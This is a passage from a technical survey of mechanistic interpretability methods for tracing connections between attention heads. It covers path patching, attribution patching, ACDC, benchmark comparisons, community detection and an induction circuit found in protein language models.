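Wang and colleagues traced the indirect-object circuit with path patching. It needs an original text, on which the model shows the behaviour, and an altered text that lacks the relevant information. For the Mary and John sentence, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurs twice. Suppose the sender is S-inhibition head 7.9 and the receiver is the query of name mover 9.9. The test takes four runs:

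1. Run the model on the altered text and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the original text and save every head's output.
3. Run it on the original text again, but give 7.9 its output from the altered text and hold all other heads at their saved original outputs. Let the MLPs and normalisation steps respond as usual. Save the query that 9.9 would now form at the final "to".
4. Run it on the original text once more, replacing only 9.9's query with the saved one. Let everything after it respond, and compare the logit difference with that of the unmodified run.

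Step 3 holds the other heads fixed, so the measurement excludes effects that pass through them, such as head 7.9 affecting head 9.9 through head 8.6. It still includes effects that pass from 7.9 to 9.9 through an MLP, which the coupling coefficient between two heads leaves out.

The result depends on the altered text. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that replacing one name with a random name turns the task into choosing the correct name over a random one. A small change in the logit difference doesn't rule out a connection, because later heads can compensate in step 4, as the backup name movers do, so it helps to also record the change in the receiver's attention, which a researcher can compute from step 3.

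GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible links between heads, counting queries, keys and values separately. For each pair of texts, steps 1 and 2 take one run each. Step 3 takes one run for each of the 132 heads that have a later head to send to, since one run can record the input every receiver would get. Step 4 takes one run per link. The total is 28,646 runs for one pair of texts, or about 5.7 million for 200 pairs. Without step 4, each pair takes only 134 runs, but they only show changes in the receivers' inputs.

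Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs but avoided most of these runs. They patched from each head to a whole group of receivers, such as the queries of all the name movers, and then worked backwards only from the heads with large effects.

The same technique can test many routes together. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) applies it to a two-layer model without MLPs that has one previous-token head and two induction heads. Patching all routes through the two induction heads produced an average absolute change in loss of 0.702 per token. This is a baseline for testing narrower hypotheses, such as that only the link from the previous-token head matters.

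### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these changes at once from a gradient. Let $e$ be what one component passes to another, and let $L$ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference. The estimated effect of replacing the original value with the altered one is

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{alt}} - e_{\text{orig}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{orig}}}$$

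Two forward passes give the values of $e$, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every link. GPT-2 small therefore needs three passes per pair of texts instead of 28,646.

The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change, which is often false for attention. Suppose an induction head puts 99.3% of its attention on the correct token, whose score is 5 higher than it would need to get half of the attention. If a previous-token head contributes 8 to this score, removing its contribution would cut the attention to 4.7%, a drop of about 95 percentage points. But the softmax is almost flat at 99.3%, so attribution patching, which relies on the gradient at that point, would estimate a drop of only about 5 points and nearly miss a connection on which the behaviour depends.

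A common remedy, called integrated gradients, is to average the gradient over several points between the altered and original values. With five evenly spaced points, the estimate in this example rises to 0.91. EAP-IG, which applies this method to connections, can use points between the input embeddings of the two texts or between activations inside the model. The second variant takes more computation because its number of runs also grows with the number of layers.

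In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared the plain estimate with exact patching in a small model that completes documentation for Python functions, and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). They also fitted a line with a slope of 0.531 and concluded that the estimate is about twice the true effect. The slope alone doesn't show this, because two sets of scores with equal spread and this correlation would give a slope of $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$. For the links with the largest errors, however, the effect levelled off as they gradually changed the value, so the estimate was too high for those links.

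The method also fails completely when $L$ is KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and every link gets a score of zero.

### Automated searches from a behaviour

Several methods use these interventions to search for a circuit automatically. They treat the model as a graph in which heads, MLPs and embeddings are nodes and every possible connection is an edge.

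ACDC (Automated Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. For each edge, it replaces the value the edge carries with the value from the altered text, and permanently removes the edge if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold. This takes one run per edge. Each decision depends on which edges ACDC has already removed, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) finds that the result changes with the order in which ACDC tests the edges. For example, if either of two edges is enough for the behaviour, ACDC tends to remove whichever it tests first.

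Syed and colleagues propose edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores every edge with the gradient estimate and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Because EAP scores each edge separately, it may give low scores to two edges that can replace each other, and so drop both.

Edge Pruning gives every edge an adjustable gate. It trains the gates to preserve the model's behaviour while closing as many as possible, then rounds each gate to open or closed. Because the gates adapt to one another, the method can account for some of this redundancy, but it needs a training run. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) trains the gates on 13,000 examples with three random seeds.

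These searches often ignore where in the text an edge matters. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which applies EAP to a non-transformer model, adds up each edge's scores over all token positions. If an edge helps at the second "John" and hurts at another word, the two effects can cancel. Position-aware discovery gives each edge a separate score at each position. It needs texts whose positions correspond, either because they share a template or because someone has marked the matching parts. Wang and colleagues worked position by position by hand, and their circuit uses 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

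All of these methods start from one behaviour and return the edges that affect it. The method based on families starts from what heads do across the model and then tests which families are connected. An automated search can find a head that fits no label, but it doesn't show what the head does, and it misses any edge that carries the same information on both texts. A researcher can easily combine the two approaches by running a search and then checking, for example, how many of its strongest edges join a duplicate-token head to an S-inhibition head.

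### How the searches rank

*MIB* compares search methods by keeping a given share of a model's edges, replacing what the others carry with values from an altered text, and calculating

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference. The benchmark averages over circuits of different sizes. CPR is the average of $f$, and higher is better. CMD is the average of $|1-f|$, and lower is better. The table shows CMD on the indirect-object task. The last column comes from a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. It measures how well each method separates true edges from false ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what guessing should give.

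| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Learned gates (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.74 |
| Information-flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

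Across all tasks, Mueller and colleagues found that the inputs version of EAP-IG did best on average. The last column is the most relevant to finding connections, but it covers only one model. Strangely, exact patching, which EAP tries to approximate, did worse than guessing there. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because exact patching is so slow, and that the effects of single edges may not predict the effects of several edges together.

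The ranking also gives little information about small circuits. The averages weight all circuit sizes equally, so circuits with less than a tenth of the edges make up only a tenth of the score. A method could recover nothing until it kept about 3% of the edges and still get a CMD of 0.03.

This may partly explain why ACDC, which is missing from these results, does so well in another comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares circuits of the size that ACDC chose. In the four larger models it tests, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG's kept only 2–15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to perform comparably. Syed and colleagues had found EAP better than ACDC on two of three tasks, but they measured overlap with circuits found by hand, not whether the circuits worked.

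Newer entries have improved on the original *MIB* results, mostly on CPR. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that the best CPR came from averaging three versions of EAP with an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores. This combination reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG, and both had a CMD of 0.03. A CPR above 1 means the circuits prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does. A method can score above 1 by leaving out heads that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, so CPR is a poor guide to how the model works.

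The most recent comparison, in *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), shows the same problem. The paper tests its own method, JuntaLearner, against the one in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which learns importance scores by training. Over 12 combinations of model and task, the average CMD was about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution. Matryoshka attribution had the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. The circuits compared consist of whole heads and MLPs, so the result doesn't show which method is better at finding connections.

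For now, a sensible approach is to shortlist edges with EAP-IG and check the shortlist with ACDC or path patching. Syed and colleagues found that running ACDC on the edges EAP kept worked better than EAP alone. *CircuitKIT* (2026) puts EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC in one library so that users can compare their results, and recommends EAP-IG as the default.

### Splitting an unmodified run

The residual stream is a sum of earlier outputs, so an attention score is a sum too. If $\Delta_c(j)$ is what component $c$ wrote at position $j$, then

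$$s_{ij} = \sum_c x_i^\top W_{QK}\, \Delta_c(j)$$

Each term is one component's contribution to the score through the keys. A similar sum over $x_i$ gives the contributions through the queries. We can calculate every term from one forward run if we hold the normalisation scale at its value in that run. Unlike the weights alone, the terms reflect what the heads output on this text.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, use singular value decomposition to break the score down further:

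$$s_{ij} = \sum_\ell \sigma_\ell\,(a_\ell^\top x_i)(b_\ell^\top x_j)$$

On indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 small, a few of these terms often account for most of a score. Franco and Crovella treat the corresponding directions as a signal and look for earlier heads whose output lies along them. Their method resembles the component scores of Merullo and colleagues, except that the components to examine depend on the text.

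Information-flow routes, which Ferrando and Voita introduced in 2024, use a simpler measure. If $y$ is the whole vector at some point and $z$ is one component's contribution to it, the score is

$$\max\big(\lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z\rVert_1,\; 0\big)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. If $y = (3, 1)$ and $z = (2, 0)$, removing $z$ shrinks the sum from 4 to 2, so the score is 2. A contribution that mostly cancels others scores zero. The LM Transparency Tool, an open-source interactive viewer, displays the resulting routes for a chosen text.

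This measure compares a writer's output with the entire vector, not with the part that a given reader's matrices pick up. All heads that read the same vector therefore appear to depend on the same writers, and the measure can't show which of two heads in the same layer reads a signal. This weakness probably contributes to the method's poor CMD, which is close to or worse than random on two of the three models in the benchmark table. On the model with the known circuit, the method did as well as one version of EAP-IG.

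### QK attributions

QK attributions split the residual stream into features instead of component outputs. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, train sparse autoencoders on each layer of the stream and write the score as

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{f,g} a_f(i)\,a_g(j)\; v_f^\top W_{QK}\, v_g \;+\; \text{terms with the bias or error}$$

Here $v_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, and $a_f(i)$ is how active it is at position $i$. The error is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. To choose which heads to examine, they also calculate how much each head contributes to carrying a feature $f$ at position $j$ to a feature $g$ at position $i$:

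$$a_f(j)\,a_g(i)\,\big(v_g^\top W_{OV}\, v_f\big)\,A_{ij}$$

In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", and Claude Haiku 3.5 completes it with "Sally". At the first "Sally", one group of heads matches a query for a first name with a key for a title such as "Aunt", and copies the information that Sally is an aunt. At the second "Aunt", another group has queries for names in general and for names of aunts or uncles in particular. The second group's keys contain information that the first group wrote, which is called K-composition.

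They tested this by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of the heads that mattered most, about 3–10% of all heads. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". When they froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

This method shows much more about what a connection carries than a single score does. But it links features, so the researcher still has to work out which heads wrote them, and the error terms can obscure this. For this reason, Kamath and colleagues could not fully trace how the model forms its "correct answer" features in a multiple-choice example. The method also explains only a raw score, while the attention a token gets depends on the other tokens' scores too.

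### Tracing one link with HeadVis

Luger and colleagues used QK attributions to find the K-composition link in their Zambia example, where a head attends from "Ivory" to an unremarkable "a". They traced it in three steps:

1. QK attributions showed that the strongest interaction was between an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. The word "a" has nothing to do with Zambia, so an earlier component must have written the feature there.
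2. The only earlier word related to Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to rank all heads by their attention from "a" to this word.
3. They examined the OV circuit of an earlier head that attended to "chikumbuso", and found that it writes the same Zambian features that the later head's keys read.

Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.10. Substituting each of 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27, so part of the original effect seems specific to Ivory Coast. These swaps change the later head's query, so they support the claim that it compares countries, but not the claim that the earlier head supplies the Zambian feature. Testing the second claim would require removing the earlier head's output at "a", which Luger and colleagues don't report doing.

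The open-source release of HeadVis doesn't include the crucial tool from step 2, which ranks heads on a chosen token pair. Users can replace it fairly easily by running the model, reading each head's attention between the two tokens, and sorting the heads by that value.

### The lookup graph

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, trace connections through the whole model from one run. They fix all attention weights and neuron activations at their values from that run, then pass credit for the predicted token's score backwards through the model. At each head, they first divide the credit among the positions it attends to. They then split each position's share equally between keys, queries and values, and divide each part among the components that wrote the relevant input. The trace can also start from any head, to rank the components that feed it.

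They checked these rankings against the indirect-object circuit on 100 sentences. Each cell in the table gives the median rank of the highest-ranked head with that role, then the share of traces that included such a head. A dash means no trace included one.

| Reader and input | S-inhibition | Induction | Duplicate-token | Previous-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers, queries | 1 (100%) | 4 (63%) | 18 (5%) | 10 (56%) |
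| Name movers, keys | 10 (48%) | 14 (27%) | 13 (19%) | 14 (46%) |
| S-inhibition, values | – | 2 (96%) | 1 (95%) | 10 (21%) |
| S-inhibition, keys | – | 5 (93%) | 4 (91%) | 13 (4%) |
| Induction, keys | – | 21 (3%) | 8 (10%) | 3 (98%) |
| Induction, queries | – | 2 (25%) | 1 (100%) | 10 (36%) |

The method makes no interventions, yet the main connections that Wang and colleagues established by path patching all rank near the top, and for the right input to the receiving head. For example, S-inhibition heads rank first for the name movers' queries but only tenth for their keys.

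However, the last row shows that a large contribution doesn't always matter. A duplicate-token head ranks first for the induction heads' queries and appears in every trace, but Wang and colleagues found no significant effect when they patched the routes into these queries.

The table also leaves out layer 0, whose heads contribute heavily on every text. If they are included, the S-inhibition heads fall to third for the name movers' queries, and the previous-token heads fall to seventh for the induction heads' keys. Leaving out layer 0 removes two of the three duplicate-token heads, so the duplicate-token column depends entirely on head 3.0.

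To distinguish general contributions from specific ones, Chen and colleagues repeated the traces on sentences without a repeated name. Head 3.0's share of the credit reaching the S-inhibition heads fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, while duplicate-token head 0.1's share rose from 10.8% to 14.7%. The comparison works well for head 3.0, but it means the method still needs an altered text.

Chen and colleagues also define a direct score for each link, the standard deviation of the writer's contribution to the reader's attention scores across positions. A contribution that is equal at every position doesn't change the softmax, so it scores zero. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they added up each component's scores over all later heads and compared the totals with the damage from hiding its output from those heads. The rank correlations within a layer averaged 0.72–0.86. This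 suggests the totals are informative, but it doesn't test individual links. Each correlation also used only five components, chosen to cover a wide range of scores, which tends to raise the correlation.

### Correlated activity

Some researchers call attention heads "functionally connected" if they are active on the same texts. The term comes from brain research, where it means that activity in two regions is statistically related. Two regions can be functionally connected without either one sending anything to the other, and the same is true of attention heads.

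Heads can be correlated without passing information to each other, as are the five heads that Xu found in the first layer of OLMo 1B. Heads in different layers can also be correlated just because they respond to the same property of the text.

A head can also transmit information to another head without their activity being correlated. A previous-token head attends to the previous token in nearly every text, so its activity hardly varies and can't correlate strongly with anything. An induction head may still depend on it completely. The two heads also act at different positions, so measuring both at the last token, as Xu's clustering does, misses the relevant activity of the previous-token head.

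Correlation can still help researchers choose which heads to examine together. But two correlated heads should count as connected in a candidate circuit only if path patching, or at least a decomposition of the later head's input, supports the connection.

### The tools compared

Any figures below for the computation required are for GPT-2 small. TransformerLens, an open-source library for studying transformers, calculates the coupling coefficient between two heads under the name "composition score".

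| Tool | Input | Meaning of an edge | Cost | Causal? | Public code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling coefficient | Weights | The reader's input directions overlap the writer's output directions | 0.1 seconds for all pairs | No | TransformerLens |
| Component scores | Weights | One part of a head lines up with another head | Up to 64 scores per link | No | Short to write |
| Projection kernel | Weights | The subspaces of two heads overlap | One small matrix product per link | No | Short to write |
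| Path patching | Pairs of texts | Changing what the sender passes on changes the output | 28,646 runs per pair of texts for all links | Yes | Yes |
| EAP | Pairs of texts | Estimated effect of that change | Two forward runs and one backward pass per pair | Estimate of a causal effect | Yes |
| EAP-IG | Pairs of texts | The same, averaged over several points | About five times EAP, more for the activations version | Estimate of a causal effect | Yes |
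| ACDC | Pairs of texts | Removing the edge changes the predictions, given earlier removals | One run per edge | Yes | Yes |
| Edge Pruning | Pairs of texts | The edge's gate stays open after training | A training run | Yes | Yes |
| Information-flow routes | One text | The writer supplies part of the vector that the reader receives | One run | No | Yes, for non-commercial use |
| Singular-vector signals | One text | The writer supplies the directions behind the reader's attention | One run and a decomposition of the weights | No | Short to write |
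| QK attributions | One text and trained features | A query feature and a key feature raise the score together | One run, after training the autoencoders | No, but steering can test it | Not in the open attribution-graph tool at publication |
| HeadVis | One text and a token pair | An earlier head writes features that a later head's keys match | One run, after training the features | No | In part, without the ranking on a token pair |
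| Lookup graph | One text, plus an altered one to interpret it | The writer receives part of the reader's credit | One run and a backward trace | No | Yes |
| Co-activation | Many texts | Two heads tend to be active together | One run per text | No | Standard statistics software |

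## Assembling a candidate circuit from families and connections

To turn families and measured connections into a candidate circuit, the researcher has to pick out the heads and links that could produce the behaviour together, and say what each one is supposed to do. Wang used the weights to select 1,051 links between heads in GPT-2 small, and most of them probably have nothing to do with any given task.

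### The assembly procedure

1. Fix the behaviour and the token positions. For induction, the behaviour is predicting B at the end of "A B … A", and the positions are the first A, the B and the second A.
2. Choose the families. List the functions that would be enough to produce the behaviour, and find a family for each. If no family fits a function, leave a gap in the candidate instead of using the nearest label.
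3. Keep the connections that could do the job. The writer must be in an earlier layer than the reader, and its output must enter the right input at the right position.
4. Merge the heads of each family into one node, and record how many of its members have each link.
5. Prune. Drop any node or link that the behaviour doesn't seem to need, but keep a list of these, since some may be backups.
6. Write down what each remaining link should carry, in enough detail that an experiment could show the description to be wrong.

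Merging each family's heads into a single node can create loops in the diagram when a family spans several layers. Suppose one family has heads in layers 3 and 8, and another has a head in layer 5. The merged diagram may then have arrows in both directions between the two families, although information in the model only moves from earlier layers to later ones. Splitting the first family into an early and a late node removes the loop. Merging also hides any links between heads of the same family.

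### Induction in GPT-2 small

Induction needs two families, previous-token heads and induction heads. Wang identifies five induction heads on repeated random text (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10). Only 5.5 and 6.9 also belong to the indirect-object circuit, so a researcher can't copy a family's members from one behaviour to another.

The link that step 3 calls for is K-composition from a previous-token head to the induction heads, and 4.11 has the highest K-composition score of all possible writers for each of the five. The candidate then looks like this:

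| Link | Enters through | Position | Should carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding → 4.11 | values | first A | the identity of A |
| 4.11 → induction heads | keys | B | a trace of A |
| Embedding → induction heads | queries | second A | the identity of A |
| Embedding → induction heads | values | B | the identity of B |
| Induction heads → output | – | second A | a higher score for B |

Only one of the five rows joins two heads. The other four are easy to forget, but the circuit can't work without them, and Wang's map also includes scores for the embedding and the output. We can also use the table to predict how the circuit will respond to a changed input. For example, replacing the first A with another token should remove the trace at B, so the induction heads should stop attending to B even though B is unchanged.

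An alternative route would run from a duplicate-token head to the induction heads' queries. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect from the routes into these queries, but their test used the indirect-object sentences. It therefore makes sense to prune this link from the main candidate and test it separately on repeated random text.

### Communities in the communication map

The induction candidate is easy to assemble because its mechanism was already known. Wang also tried to find groups of heads without first choosing a behaviour. In Wang's graph, two heads are linked if the selection includes at least one type of composition between them, and the link's weight is the number of types included, from one to three. The largest connected part contains 133 of the 144 heads and 717 links, 326 of which have a weight above one.

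Wang divided this graph into communities with the Louvain algorithm. It begins with every head in its own community, moves heads between communities whenever this raises a score called modularity, then treats each community as a single node and repeats. Modularity compares the links inside communities with what we would expect by chance:

$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{W_c}{W} - \left(\frac{K_c}{2W}\right)^2\right]$$

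Here $W$ is the total weight of all links, and $W_c$ is the weight of the links inside community $c$. $K_c$ is the sum of the weights of each member's links, so a link between two members counts twice. The first term is the share of the weight that lies inside the community, and the second is the share we would expect if the links joined heads at random.

The algorithm produced five communities, of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads. The one with 30 heads contains all five induction heads, previous-token head 4.11, and two of the three name movers, 9.6 and 9.9. Each community spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so the algorithm didn't just separate early heads from late ones.

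The modularity of 0.283 is not strong evidence on its own. Louvain searches for the division with the highest modularity, so it finds some in random graphs too. A standard approximation gives roughly 0.27 for a random graph with as many nodes and links. That approximation ignores the weights and the hubs, so it would be better to rewire the links at random, keeping each head's number of links and the order of the layers, and run Louvain again for comparison.

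Two other results are more convincing. When Wang ran the algorithm with ten random seeds, the average adjusted Rand index between the first partition and the others was 0.84, and the lowest was 0.67. All five induction heads were also in the same community in every run. Five heads chosen at random from the 133 would all be in the same community only about 0.2% of the time.

### What a community leaves out

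The graph is undirected, but the layer numbers show the direction of every link because only earlier heads can write to later ones. A more serious loss is that the graph doesn't record the type of composition. A link of weight one could be the K-composition that induction needs or a V-composition unrelated to induction. The weights also count the types of composition without measuring their strength, so three types that barely passed the selection count three times as much as one very strong type.

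Two heads in the same community aren't necessarily connected, either. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are in the same layer, so they can't read each other's output. They presumably share a community because they have links to many of the same heads. The communities therefore contain both heads that communicate with each other and heads that have similar neighbours, and the assembly has to distinguish the two.

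Ablating the 30 heads removes nearly all of the model's induction, so this community contains heads that matter. But the candidate table lists roles for only six of them, and it doesn't explain why two heads that copy names belong to the same group. Thirty heads in different layers could form up to 435 ordered pairs, each with three types of composition, and the list of members doesn't show which of these connections the model needs.

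In larger models, communities are even less useful as candidates. The community with the most induction heads contains 184 of the 720 attention heads in GPT-2 large and 443 of the 1,024 in Pythia 2.8B, yet in both models it does not include one of the five strongest induction heads. A community this large can narrow down where to look, but the researcher still has to go back to the original links, restore their types, and carry out steps 3 to 6 inside the community.

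### Choosing a group by its score

Wang could pick the right community because the induction heads were already known. Xu instead picks the cluster with the highest product of purity, isolation and a size factor. Xu set the range of acceptable sizes separately for each model, and says the cleanest cluster in the study guided that choice.

We can calculate the scores of four of the tested clusters from the published values if we assume that the top of each size range gives a factor of 1.

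| Cluster | Heads | Labelled | Purity | Isolation | Size factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic text | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 5.8 | 0.33 | 1.9 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic text | 25 | 12 | 0.83 | 1.45 | 1.00 | 1.2 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.47 | 0.75 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE, natural text | 22 | 2 | 0.50 or 1.00 | 2.74 | 0.73 | 1.0 or 2.0 |

Xu considers the OLMo cluster the clearest case. The OLMoE cluster has 20 unlabelled heads, yet it could score slightly higher than the OLMo cluster if its two labelled heads share a label. Counting purity over all heads would reduce the OLMoE score to at most 0.2 and leave the OLMo score at 1.9. But it would also penalise groups whose function has no label yet, and finding such groups is one of the main reasons to cluster. The Pythia cluster has 25 heads, well above Xu's range of 4 to 12 for that model, so the size requirement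 was evidently not strict.

Picking the best-looking group also inflates its statistics. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Similarly, the winning cluster's isolation score will tend to be high even if no cluster is really isolated. To correct for this, a researcher can shuffle each head's values separately across the texts, which destroys the couplings, and then rerun the clustering and selection. Repeating this many times shows how high the winning score gets by chance.

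The scoring formula doesn't use ablation results, so it doesn't directly inflate the damage measured in a later ablation. But a successful ablation of the highest-scoring cluster shows only that this cluster matters, not that clusters found this way usually do. Ablating every cluster, or at least the next few by score, would test the broader claim. The score also doesn't depend on connections from earlier to later heads, so even a high-scoring cluster is only a starting point for assembling a circuit.

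### Repeats in proteins

The fullest example of a circuit built from clustered heads comes from protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard types. The models treat each amino acid as a token and learn to fill in masked ones using the context on both sides. Many proteins contain a segment that occurs twice, sometimes with a few substitutions. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studies how two protein language models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, use one copy to fill in a masked position in the other.

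ESM-3 was tested on random sequences with an exact repeat, natural proteins with an exact repeat, and natural proteins in which up to half of the repeated amino acids differ. For the inexact repeats, the masked positions were next to a substitution. ESM-3 predicted the masked amino acid correctly in at least 99% of cases with exact repeats and 79% with inexact ones.

Pomerants and colleagues scored every head and MLP for causal importance before labelling the heads. They estimated the scores from gradients averaged over several points, as in EAP-IG. In the altered sequences, they replaced each amino acid in the other copy with a close evolutionary substitute. They repeated the search with five random samples of data and kept the components that appeared in at least four of the five circuits. For inexact repeats in ESM-3, this left 149 of 1,152 heads and nearly all the MLPs.

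To sort the heads into families, they described each one with nine features, averaged over about 3,000 proteins. For example, the induction score is the mean of two quantities, the head's attention between corresponding positions in the two copies and its tendency to promote the token it attends to most. The relative-position score is

$$RP = 1 - \text{sd}_q\left(\frac{k^*(q) - q}{L}\right)$$

where $k^*(q)$ is the position that gets the most attention from position $q$, $L$ is the length of the sequence, and sd is the standard deviation over all positions. A head that always attends three places back scores 1. A third feature compares how a head distributes its attention over the 20 amino acids with how common they are.

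They gave all features equal spread and ran k-means, which produced three clusters in ESM-3:

| Average over the cluster | Relative-position heads | Induction heads | Amino-acid-biased heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of heads | 99 | 7 | 43 |
| Induction score | 0.026 | 0.650 | 0.045 |
| Relative-position score | 0.992 | 0.667 | 0.817 |
| Amino-acid bias | 0.043 | 0.041 | 0.128 |
| Spread of attention (entropy, from 0 to 1) | 0.324 | 0.537 | 0.765 |
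| Change in attention on the altered sequence | 0.080 | 0.761 | 0.283 |

The induction cluster is very distinct, and the amino-acid-biased cluster is less so. Heads in the amino-acid-biased cluster stand out for spreading their attention widely as well as for favouring certain amino acids. Thirteen of the 43 also attend unusually sharply from repeated segments, so the cluster may contain more than one family.

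Pomerants and colleagues chose the number of clusters partly by inspection, after trying values from 2 to 10. In ESM-3, both measures of cluster quality supported three clusters. In ESM-C, one measure was highest for two clusters, but using two merged the relative-position and amino-acid-biased heads, so they chose three there as well.

Pomerants and colleagues had seen these three kinds of attention pattern by eye before they designed the features, so it isn't surprising that the clusters match them. They report that every feature differs significantly between the clusters, but this test is circular because k-means forms the clusters to make those features differ. It would produce significant differences even if the heads varied continuously and had no separate groups. A more informative test would form the clusters on some features and compare them on others. Pomerants and colleagues acknowledge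 that their hand-defined features may miss other behaviours.

### From clusters to a protein circuit

To connect the families, Pomerants and colleagues scored individual edges with EAP-IG and averaged the positive scores between each pair of groups. The table shows the averages for ESM-3, multiplied by 1,000. Rows are writers and columns are readers.

| | Relative-position | Induction | Amino-acid-biased | MLPs | Output |
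|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 24.72 | 0.82 | 3.91 | 11.75 | 0.00 |
| Relative-position | 0.24 | 1.56 | 0.18 | 4.18 | 2.63 |
| Induction | 1.00 | 1.92 | 0.47 | 5.38 | 40.94 |
| Amino-acid-biased | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 8.52 |
| MLPs | 0.52 | 2.02 | 0.69 | 1.55 | 65.51 |

From this table and several other measurements, they propose the following path:

1. Relative-position heads collect information about neighbouring amino acids, and neurons in early MLPs respond to amino acids with similar chemistry. Together they give matching places in the two copies similar representations.
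2. Seven induction heads, in layers 23 to 42, attend from the masked position to the corresponding position in the other copy and promote the amino acid there.
3. Late MLPs adjust the final probabilities, with a small contribution from the amino-acid-biased heads.

This path fits the table well. The input strongly affects the relative-position heads and MLPs but hardly affects the induction heads directly, which suggests that the induction heads depend on earlier processing. The path also fits the task. In the GPT-2 circuit, the induction head's query comes from the current token, but here that token is masked, so both the query and the information it matches in the keys must come from neighbouring amino acids. An induction head in this circuit therefore presumably needs Q-composition in addition to K-composition, which is all the GPT-2 version needs.

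The table can't confirm this because it doesn't separate queries, keys and values. Averaging also hides the number of edges. One edge with a score of 2 averages 2, while ten edges with a score of 1 each average 1, although their total is five times as high. Negative edges don't count, even though the paper finds that neurons responding to repeated segments often work against the correct answer. The table also contains the kind of loop that merging can produce. Relative-position heads write to induction heads (1.56) and induction heads write to relative-position heads (1.00), because relative-position heads occur throughout the model. Splitting the relative-position node into an early and a late one would make the diagram clearer.

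The main test of the circuit is whether it still works when everything outside it gets its values from the altered sequence. Pomerants and colleagues required circuits to retain 85% of the model's performance, measured by the log probability of the correct amino acid. The circuits needed about 17% of the components for inexact repeats and 14% for exact ones. The circuit for inexact repeats also worked on exact repeats, but the circuits for exact repeats didn't fully work on inexact ones. This is good evidence that the inexact task uses the same mechanism as the exact task, plus additional parts.

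However, these results would be the same if the heads had been sorted into different families, because the test depends only on which components are in the circuit. Testing the families would require intervening on each one separately. For example, removing the relative-position heads' output from the induction heads' queries and keys should stop the induction heads from finding the corresponding position. Replacing a neighbouring amino acid with a chemically similar one should disturb the induction heads' attention less than replacing it with a dissimilar one.

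The choice of altered sequence could also have affected the result. Because the substitutes are chemically similar, a neuron that only registers the type of amino acid may respond almost equally to both versions and get a low score. Pomerants and colleagues repeated the search with altered sequences based on permutation, and recovered 83% of the important neurons and 73.5% of those with a biological label. The neurons with a biological label are therefore somewhat more sensitive to this choice, but the search found most of them either way.

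### Connections first, labels second

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) assigned the labels last in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, a study of arithmetic. They gave language models examples of addition in which every answer is one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by "3+3=". Models that pick up the pattern answer 7. The altered prompt gives the usual answers in its examples, so the model should answer 6.

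Ye and colleagues used path patching on Gemma-2 9B, working backwards from the output. They measured how far replacing part of the model's activity moved it from 7 towards 6:

$$r = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{off-by-one}}}{F_{\text{off-by-one}} - F_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

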